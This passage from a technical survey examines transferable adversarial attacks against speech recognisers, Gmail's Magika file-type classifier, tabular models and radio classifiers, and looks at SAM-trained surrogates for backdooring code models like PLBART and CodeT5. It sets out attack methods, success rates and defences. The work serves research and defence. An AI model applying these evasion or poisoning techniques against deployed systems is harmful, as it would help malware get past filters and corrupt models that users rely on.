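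With so much noise, the perturbation may have contained something close to real speech. Chen and colleagues found that the timing of the characters in "weather" was closer to that of synthesised speech when they started from shorter clips, and that two-second clips gave the best results. A recogniser that responds to speech-like sounds is working as intended. This could also explain why "turn off the light" worked 87 times on Microsoft's service but never on the next version of DeepSpeech, which is much more closely related to the surrogate.

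The disagreement therefore depends partly on which attacks are counted. Faint perturbations that carry an unrelated command did not transfer between DeepSpeech models, while louder ones that resemble the command sometimes transfer even to unrelated systems. In the second study, each command also came from a single song clip, so its evidence is five successful commands out of ten, not hundreds of independent successes.

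### Untargeted attacks and newer recognisers

Olivier and Raj compared the two kinds of attack on LSTMs, transformers and versions of Wav2Vec2, all trained on LibriSpeech. Wav2Vec2 first learns from unlabelled recordings by predicting hidden parts of each recording from the rest, a stage called self-supervised pretraining. It then trains on transcribed speech.

On clean recordings, all targets in the table had a WER between 3% and 6%. The untargeted attacks had an SNR of 25 dB. "Hours" means hours of transcribed speech.

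| Surrogate | Target | Untargeted attack: WER against the true text | Targeted attack: WER against the attacker's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Same LSTM with a decoder added | 121% | 86% |
| LSTM | Transformer | 34% | 108% |
| Transformer | LSTM | 14% | 96% |
| Wav2Vec2, 960 hours | Wav2Vec2, 100 hours | 80% | 48% |
| Wav2Vec2, 100 hours | Wav2Vec2, 960 hours | 84% | 61% |
| Wav2Vec2, 960 hours | Larger Wav2Vec2 | 46% | 91% |
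| Larger Wav2Vec2 | Wav2Vec2, 960 hours | 37% | 63% |

Untargeted attacks transferred at least partly between every pair of models. Targeted attacks barely transferred among the LSTMs and transformers, even when the surrogate and target shared most of their weights. They partly succeeded between Wav2Vec2 models, including from the larger model to the smaller one, which had started from different weights.

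Olivier and Raj also attacked the pretrained part of Wav2Vec2 alone, without using a transcript. They searched for the perturbation $\delta$ that maximised $\|c(x+\delta)-c(x)\|_2^2$, where $c(x)$ is the network's internal representation of the input. At 20 dB, this raised the WER of the two recognisers built on that network to 82% and 96%. The WER of the larger Wav2Vec2 reached only 10%, so this attack depended heavily on shared pretrained weights, as similar attacks on image encoders do.

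### Self-supervised pretraining

In *Watch What You Pretrain For*, Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022) followed this up with a stronger targeted attack. For each of 85 LibriSpeech sentences, the target was the transcript of an unrelated sentence of similar length. They ran the attack for 10,000 steps on two self-supervised surrogates together, Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT. To limit overfitting, they kept the perturbation that worked best on a third model.

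The adversarial examples were tested on 12 other recognisers at about 30 dB. Here the targeted success rate is 100% minus the word error rate (WER) against the attacker's text, or zero if the WER exceeds 100%.

| Target's pretraining | Models | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised, on the same kind of recordings as the surrogates | 6 | 50% to 81% | 100% |
| Self-supervised, on partly or entirely different recordings | 2 | 20% to 22% | 100% |
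| Not self-supervised | 4 | 6% to 7.5% | 63% to 91% |

This is targeted transfer with perturbations far fainter than those used against Microsoft's service. But the score is based on individual words, so 50% could mean that every transcript was half right, not that half of the attacks produced the full text. The DeepSpeech experiments counted only complete transcripts as successes.

To test whether pretraining was the cause, Olivier and colleagues trained Wav2Vec2 networks from scratch on 960 hours of transcribed speech and scored the attacks by character. Two unrelated sentences would score about 15% to 20%. Attacks from fully trained Wav2Vec2 surrogates with pretraining scored 25% to 47% on pretrained targets with different starting weights, but only 7% to 11% on the networks trained from scratch. Attacks between the two networks trained from scratch scored 19% and 23%, so sharing an architecture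 and training data wasn't enough for the attacks to transfer.

The networks trained from scratch were less accurate, which could have affected the comparison. One control for this was a pretrained model whose training included only ten hours of transcribed speech. Its WER was 11.1%, close to the 11.3% of the smaller network trained from scratch. It was still vulnerable to attacks from the two large pretrained surrogates, which scored about 43%. When it was the surrogate, its attacks on those two models scored only 13% and 6%, compared with about 2.5% for the network trained from scratch. The evidence that pretraining makes a target vulnerable is therefore stronger than the evidence that pretraining alone makes a good surrogate.

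Olivier and colleagues suggest that for an attack with a precise target to transfer, the networks need to share more features. A network trained on transcripts can rely on some of many redundant features of speech, so two networks may rely on different ones. Predicting hidden parts of the recording requires a much fuller set of features, so different networks would share more of them. They did not measure this overlap directly.

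Two smaller experiments support the first part of the explanation. The first attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier so that its top $k$ labels appeared in a chosen order. The attack transferred more than 30% of the time with one label. Transfer fell to about 10% as $k$ grew, even though the attack still worked on the surrogate more than 95% of the time. The second experiment used five small speech recognisers without this pretraining and tried only to add the word "But" at the start of the transcript, which transferred 18% of the time on average.

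### From a public model to its fine-tuned versions

Many organisations fine-tune a public speech recogniser on their own recordings. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker with only the public model can disrupt the private one. They took two sizes of OpenAI's Whisper recogniser and versions of Wav2Vec2 and MMS, and fine-tuned each on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. The attacks were untargeted and kept the SNR at 27 dB or higher.

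On average, perturbations made on the public model raised the fine-tuned model's word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. Whisper was affected almost as badly as the self-supervised models, so untargeted transfer between a model and its descendants doesn't depend on self-supervised pretraining.

TransferBreaker is also the name of their defence. During fine-tuning, it adds perturbed recordings to the training data, choosing at random between two kinds. One kind comes from the fixed public model. The other combines gradients from the public model and the model in training. The total loss is

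$$L(f_t(x),y)+4\,L(f_t(x+\delta),y)+\frac{2.5}{d}\,\big\|h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\big\|_2^2 .$$

The last term keeps the private model's internal representation of the perturbed recording, $h_t(x+\delta)$, close to the public model's representation of the clean one. Here $d$ is the number of values in the representation.

The first kind of perturbation follows directly from the first-order theory of transfer. It trains the private model to respond less in the one direction that the attacker is expected to use. Standard adversarial fine-tuning tries to make the model less sensitive in every direction, which is harder. These are the average word error rates:

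| Fine-tuning | Whisper, clean | Whisper, attacked | Wav2Vec2 and MMS, clean | Wav2Vec2 and MMS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16% | 88% | 17% | 97% |
| Standard adversarial | 18% | 46% | 22% | 40% |
| TransferBreaker | 17% | 27% | 20% | 29% |

Across all four models, the attack added 76 points to the WER after ordinary fine-tuning and 9 after TransferBreaker. However, TransferBreaker raised the WER on clean recordings by 2.5 points.

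The defence is weaker if the attacker knows about it. An attacker can apply TransferBreaker to the public model with their own recordings and use the result as a surrogate. In tests on three of the models in Polish and Portuguese, attacks from these surrogates gave an average WER of 43%, compared with 24% for attacks from the public model.

### Speaker recognition

A speaker-recognition system uses similar features and networks but identifies the voice instead of transcribing the words. It outputs a probability for each known speaker, so it has no decoding step. Abdullah and colleagues cite earlier work in which targeted attacks transferred between such systems when the systems ignored what the speaker said. This fits their own experiment, where transfer rose to 99% once the small recogniser gave only one label per recording. They suggest that also checking the spoken words could protect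 a system, because the attack would then have to fool a speech recogniser too.

### Training the speech surrogate

None of these studies trained a speech surrogate with early stopping, weight averaging, LGV or SAM, but they do show that the amount of training data matters. Against a large Wav2Vec2, a smaller Wav2Vec2 surrogate scored 45% after training on 960 hours of transcribed speech, 13% after ten hours and 8% after one. Pretraining a large Wav2Vec2 surrogate on 60,000 hours of recordings instead of 960 raised its score by 13 to 22 points against four of five targets.

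The nearest equivalent to LGV is using dropout during the attack. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units, typically a tenth in these models. Olivier and colleagues kept it on while they optimised the perturbation, so every step used a slightly different version of the surrogate. Switching off a unit is equivalent to setting its outgoing weights to zero, so this is a weight-space technique that needs no extra training. Without dropout, the attack fooled the surrogate faster but did much worse on other models. However, the evidence they plot comes from a single recording. Dropout also didn't make attacks transfer between recognisers that lacked self-supervised pretraining.

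Pretrained recognisers would be the best models for testing LGV or SAM, because targeted attacks already transfer between them often enough to reveal an improvement. With DeepSpeech, a surrogate could become more similar to the target model while its attacks still never produced a complete target transcript. Counting near-miss transcripts or testing untargeted attacks would detect such a change.

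## Malware detection, source code and other structured data

An attacker working with files, code or tables can't simply follow the surrogate's gradient, because a small change can make these inputs invalid, which isn't true of recordings. Changing one byte of a program may stop it from running, and changing one number in a customer's record may make it inconsistent with another.

### Which changes keep the input valid

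A changed file must still open as the same type of file and do what it did before. Most formats require particular bytes in particular places, and some contain checksums or pointers that have to match the rest of the file. Changed source code must still compile and behave the same way, so an attacker who renames a variable has to rename it everywhere and can't give two variables the same name. A row of a table must describe something possible, so a salary can't be negative, for example, and related columns have to agree.

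The simplest solution is to change only what can't do harm, as Demontis and colleagues did when they added features to Android malware but removed none. With tables, the attacker can also follow the gradient and then repair the result. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, used an attack that adds two things to the gradient-sign loop, a penalty for each rule $k$ and a repair step $R$:

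$$x_{i+1} = R\Big(\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_i + \alpha_i\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\big[L(x_i,y) - \textstyle\sum_k \mathrm{penalty}_k(x_i)\big]\big\}\Big).$$

As an invented example, suppose a credit record lists 9 open accounts out of 10, and the gradient attack raises the number of open accounts to 12. If the penalty is the number of open accounts above the total, it is now 2. The repair step might then reduce the open accounts to 10, leaving a change of 1 instead of 3. If the gradient attack fails, a slower evolutionary search looks for rows that fool the surrogate, stay close to the original and satisfy the rules.

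In *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma*, Alevcan, Ali and colleagues (2026) described Windows programs by 30 numerical features and used a small neural network to attack a random forest. A one-step attack succeeded up to 52.9% of the time and a ten-step attack up to 45.2%. They neither required the altered features to be valid nor converted them back into a program, and they acknowledge that the rates are therefore an upper bound. Some of the features are yes-or-no flags or counts, such as the number of sections, which can't take fractional values in a real file. The rates also include the forest's ordinary errors, which affected 11.8% of unmodified files. The neural network was trained on the forest's outputs, so the attacker also needed to query the forest.

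Alevcan and colleagues suggest that the ten-step attack did worse because it overfitted to the surrogate. An overfitted attack should do better on the surrogate, but their published ratios imply that both attacks fooled it about 66% of the time at every perturbation size. A simpler explanation is that the ten-step attack made smaller changes, by 21% on average in Euclidean length.

### A production malware system

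Gmail first runs a quick check of attachments for known malware. A neural network called Magika then helps identify each file's type so that Gmail can send it to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDF documents. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika rather than the scanners. If Magika misidentifies a malicious file, Gmail sends it to an unsuitable scanner, which may miss the malware.

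Magika is a convolutional network that reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. Google had published Magika's weights, and Gmail was using the same ones, so the attacker could compute gradients on an exact copy. At each step, the attack uses the gradient to choose which bytes to change, tries several new values and keeps the best.

Nasr and colleagues fooled Magika on 90% of 1,130 files of 113 types by changing five bytes per file, without requiring the files to remain valid. When they restricted the attack to bytes that could change without damaging the file, it reached a 90% success rate with 13 changed bytes in the seven common formats they tested.

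The 90% figure is the rate at which Magika misidentified files, not the rate at which malware got through Gmail. The researchers report one successful demonstration against the whole system, in which they sent a malicious PDF between their own accounts with Gmail's permission. The file also had to get past other checks. These results are not evidence of transfer, because the surrogate was a public copy of the deployed model.

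The transfer tests used substitutes trained independently on similar files, with different starting weights and a different data order. Examples made on one substitute fooled the target 35% of the time with ten changed bytes, compared with at least 90% for the exact copy. Attacking several substitutes together worked much better, and with enough of them the attack was nearly as successful as a direct one. These tests used files of all 113 types, while the validity tests covered only seven formats, so the transfer rates probably don't reflect the drop in success from keeping files valid.

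Nasr and colleagues then looked for a way to make the private model differ from the public one:

- Using a different architecture lowered transfer, but an attacker could recover much of the loss by training substitutes with varied depths, filter sizes and layer widths.
- Reading different parts of the file lowered it further. An attacker who trained up to 4,096 substitutes with varied reading positions still got above 90%.
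- Adversarial training protected the private model against changes up to the size used in training, and failed almost completely beyond it. Training against ten-byte changes reduced accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and training against 15-byte changes reduced it to below 90%.

Another defence applies the first-order theory of transfer directly. It fine-tunes the public model to stay accurate while lowering the cosine between its input gradients and the private model's:

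$$L = L_{\mathrm{class}} + \lambda\,\cos(g_{\mathrm{public}},\,g_{\mathrm{private}}).$$

This made the released model a worse surrogate with little loss of accuracy. But an attacker who trained more models with the same objective could again find examples that transferred.

The defence that Gmail adopted scrambles the input with a secret key before the network processes it. It divides the 1,536 bytes into blocks of 16 and applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method that normally uses at least ten. One round is weak encryption, but it leaves enough structure for a network trained on scrambled files to recognise their types, while more rounds reduced accuracy sharply. An attacker with 512 substitute networks, each trained with a different key, succeeded against this defence only 20% of the time with 50 changed bytes.

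The scrambling resembles the tokenisation mismatch between text models, except that the defender chooses it and keeps it secret. It doesn't make the network robust in general, because an attacker with the key and weights could still attack it directly, and a large number of random changes can also cause errors. Nasr and colleagues point out that the number of changed bytes is an imperfect measure of difficulty. An altered photograph has to look the same to a person, but malware only has to work, so its author may be willing to change thousands of bytes.

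These experiments varied the surrogates' random seeds, architecture and input processing, but not how SGD ran. Extra surrogates helped a lot, and LGV could produce more of them with little extra computation, but all the models from one LGV run would share an architecture and a key. Since even 512 different keys achieved little against the deployed defence, variants with the same wrong key would be unlikely to defeat it.

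### Tables and tree-based models

Random forests and boosted decision trees such as XGBoost are still common for tabular data. They have no input gradient, so an attacker who wants to use gradients needs a different kind of model as a surrogate. Djilani and colleagues tested two tabular foundation models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, which are transformers pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables. The user supplies up to 10,000 labelled rows as context, and the model classifies new rows without further training.

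The researchers used three datasets: credit applications, legitimate and fraudulent web addresses, and records of intensive-care patients. They measured the share of positive cases that the target still classified correctly, so lower figures mean better transfer. The last column gives the figure for the most effective of five neural networks trained specifically for the dataset.

| Data | Target | No attack | TabPFNv2 surrogate | TabICL surrogate | Other tree-based surrogate | Best specialised network |
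|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | Random forest | 64.6% | 30.8% | 34.8% | 39.2% | 6.5% |
| Credit | XGBoost | 67.9% | 32.7% | 36.8% | 42.1% | 10.2% |
| Web addresses | Random forest | 95.9% | 82.2% | 86.5% | 78.8% | 76.3% |
| Web addresses | XGBoost | 97.4% | 53.1% | 61.3% | 63.0% | 46.6% |
| Intensive care | Random forest | 49.3% | 29.0% | 27.7% | 33.6% | 11.9% |
| Intensive care | XGBoost | 80.4% | 57.3% | 56.7% | 72.3% | 60.8% |

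Attacks transferred from transformers to tree-based models on all three datasets, even though the altered rows had to satisfy the rules. Both foundation models were better surrogates than the other tree-based model in five of the six comparisons. A specialised network was usually better still, but the best one varied by dataset, and an attacker who can't query the target wouldn't know which to choose.

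Transferred examples can be more effective than a direct attack. On the credit data, attacking the random forest directly reduced its accuracy to 27.5%, while examples made on a specialised network called VIME reduced it to 6.5%. The direct attack could use only the evolutionary search, whereas the attack on VIME could also use gradients.

At the other extreme, examples from a network called STG barely affected the forest, which still scored 55.4% on the credit data. STG itself scored 52.6% under direct attack, so most of these examples hadn't fooled the surrogate either. Differences between surrogates in this study therefore partly reflect how easy each one is to attack.

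Djilani and colleagues also varied the data rather than the architecture, giving the surrogate and target the same foundation model but different context rows. With TabPFNv2 on the credit data, the target's score fell from 59.6% to 46.0% when the surrogate had a tenth of the target's rows, and to 32.6% when it had 10,000 rows from the same source. It fell to 9.2% when both had exactly the same rows, which amounts to a direct attack. On the intensive-care data, the three scores were much closer together, at 36.9%, 35.4% and 30.8%.

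They didn't vary how the surrogates were trained. A foundation model needs no training for a new table, so the nearest equivalent to LGV might be to keep its weights fixed and attack it under many different sets of context rows, each of which would make it a slightly different classifier.

### Radio signals

A radio signal, like a sound recording, remains valid after any small change, so the attacker doesn't have to repair it. In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) attacked transformers that identify which of 11 methods a signal uses to encode data. A sender could add such an adversarial perturbation to their own transmission to hide the method from an eavesdropper.

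The limit on the attack is its power relative to the background noise. If PNR is the ratio of perturbation power to noise power and SNR the ratio of signal power to noise power, the permitted Euclidean length is

$$\varepsilon = \|x\|_2\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PNR}}{\mathrm{SNR}+1}}.$$

In the strongest attack tested, the perturbation had a tenth of the noise's power and the signal had ten times the noise's power. This gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.095\,\|x\|_2$, so the perturbation's norm is about a tenth of the received signal's.

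The target had 230,699 weights, while the two surrogates had 102,603 and 801,675. PGD examples from either surrogate made the target misclassify about 36% of signals, so the difference in size seems to have mattered little. Attacking the target directly caused errors on about 63%, as calculated from the paper's comparisons.

Only part of the 36% is due to the attack. When Zhang and colleagues reduced the perturbation's power to a tenth, the target still misclassified about 21% of signals, and some of those were probably ordinary errors. The surrogates also differed from the target in depth, width and the length of the pieces they cut the signal into, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of size. All three networks were transformers for the same task, which makes this a fairly easy test of transfer.

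The study varied the surrogate's architecture but not its training. It also trained the target to imitate the attention maps of a larger, adversarially trained transformer, which raised the target's accuracy from about 63% to 80% under the strongest attack generated with the smaller surrogate.

### A code surrogate trained with SAM

The most direct test of a flatness-seeking surrogate outside vision is a study of backdoors in source-code models. In *Transferable Backdoor Attacks for Code Models via Sharpness-Aware Adversarial Perturbation*, Chang, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate with SAM and used it to design triggers made of renamed variables, which make the victim's model give the attacker's chosen output.

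Variable names pose the same problem as words, because a gradient step may land between two of them. The attack therefore treats each name as a mixture, such as 70% "data" and 30% "path", and uses the gradient to shift the proportions. Two extra terms in the loss push every occurrence of a variable towards the same name and different variables towards different names. The attack finally draws one name from each mixture, and draws again if two variables get the same one.

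The surrogate was a small transformer with two encoder and two decoder layers. The victims were PLBART and CodeT5, two pretrained code models, which Chang and colleagues fine-tuned to suggest a name for a function or to summarise what it does. Poisoned examples made up 5% of the training data. The surrogate and victim each used one of three collections of Python code: Py150, CodeSearchNet and PyT. Chang and colleagues compared attacks with and without SAM on PLBART, and report these success rates, averaged over the surrogate's three possible datasets:

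| Task | Victim's dataset | Without SAM | With SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming functions | Py150 | 72.2% | 76.9% |
| Naming functions | CodeSearchNet | 91.1% | 94.6% |
| Naming functions | PyT | 77.8% | 79.4% |
| Summarising code | Py150 | 74.1% | 79.7% |
| Summarising code | CodeSearchNet | 94.2% | 96.6% |
| Summarising code | PyT | 79.9% | 83.7% |

SAM helped in all six cases, by 1.6 to 5.5 points and by 3.6 on average. Results varied about three times as much without it. The average gain was the same after applying a defence meant to remove the poisoned code. It was small compared with SAM's 31-point gain on ImageNet, but there was less room for improvement here.

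Chang and colleagues attribute the gain to better transfer between datasets. Their comparison can't confirm this, because each average includes one case in which the surrogate and victim used the same dataset. If flatness mainly helps when the dataset changes, the gain should be larger in the other two cases, but the published comparison doesn't report the cases separately.

The full attack transferred well between datasets. Against a PLBART model trained on Py150 to name functions, it succeeded 77.2% of the time with a surrogate trained on Py150 and at least 76.6% of the time with one trained on other code. The success rate of an earlier attack, AFRAIDOOR, fell from 76.5% to between 63.3% and 65.6%. But AFRAIDOOR also chooses names differently, optimising them one at a time, so the difference can't be attributed to SAM alone.

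The best neighbourhood size for SAM was 0.02, far below the 0.3 that worked for image surrogates. The two values aren't directly comparable, because the effect of a given distance depends on the number and scale of a network's weights, but they suggest that an attacker can't reuse SAM's settings across domains.

These results support using SAM for adversarial examples only by analogy. A backdoor succeeds if the victim learns the trigger during training, whereas an adversarial example has to fool a model that was not trained on anything like it. A direct test would take little new work, since an attacker could use the same two surrogates, with and without SAM, to rename variables in test programs and then try those programs on clean versions of PLBART and CodeT5.

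Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, describe a similar case in recommender systems, where an attacker creates fake user accounts to promote a product. They train the surrogate normally and apply the idea behind SAM during the attack. At each step, they move the surrogate's weights a short distance to where the attack works worst, then improve the fake accounts against that version. They report that this made the attack significantly more effective on other models in tests on three datasets.

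The argument for the method is that an attack that works on the victim model hardest to fool will work on all of them. But the method searches for that model only among versions of one surrogate with slightly changed weights, while the real victims may have an entirely different architecture.
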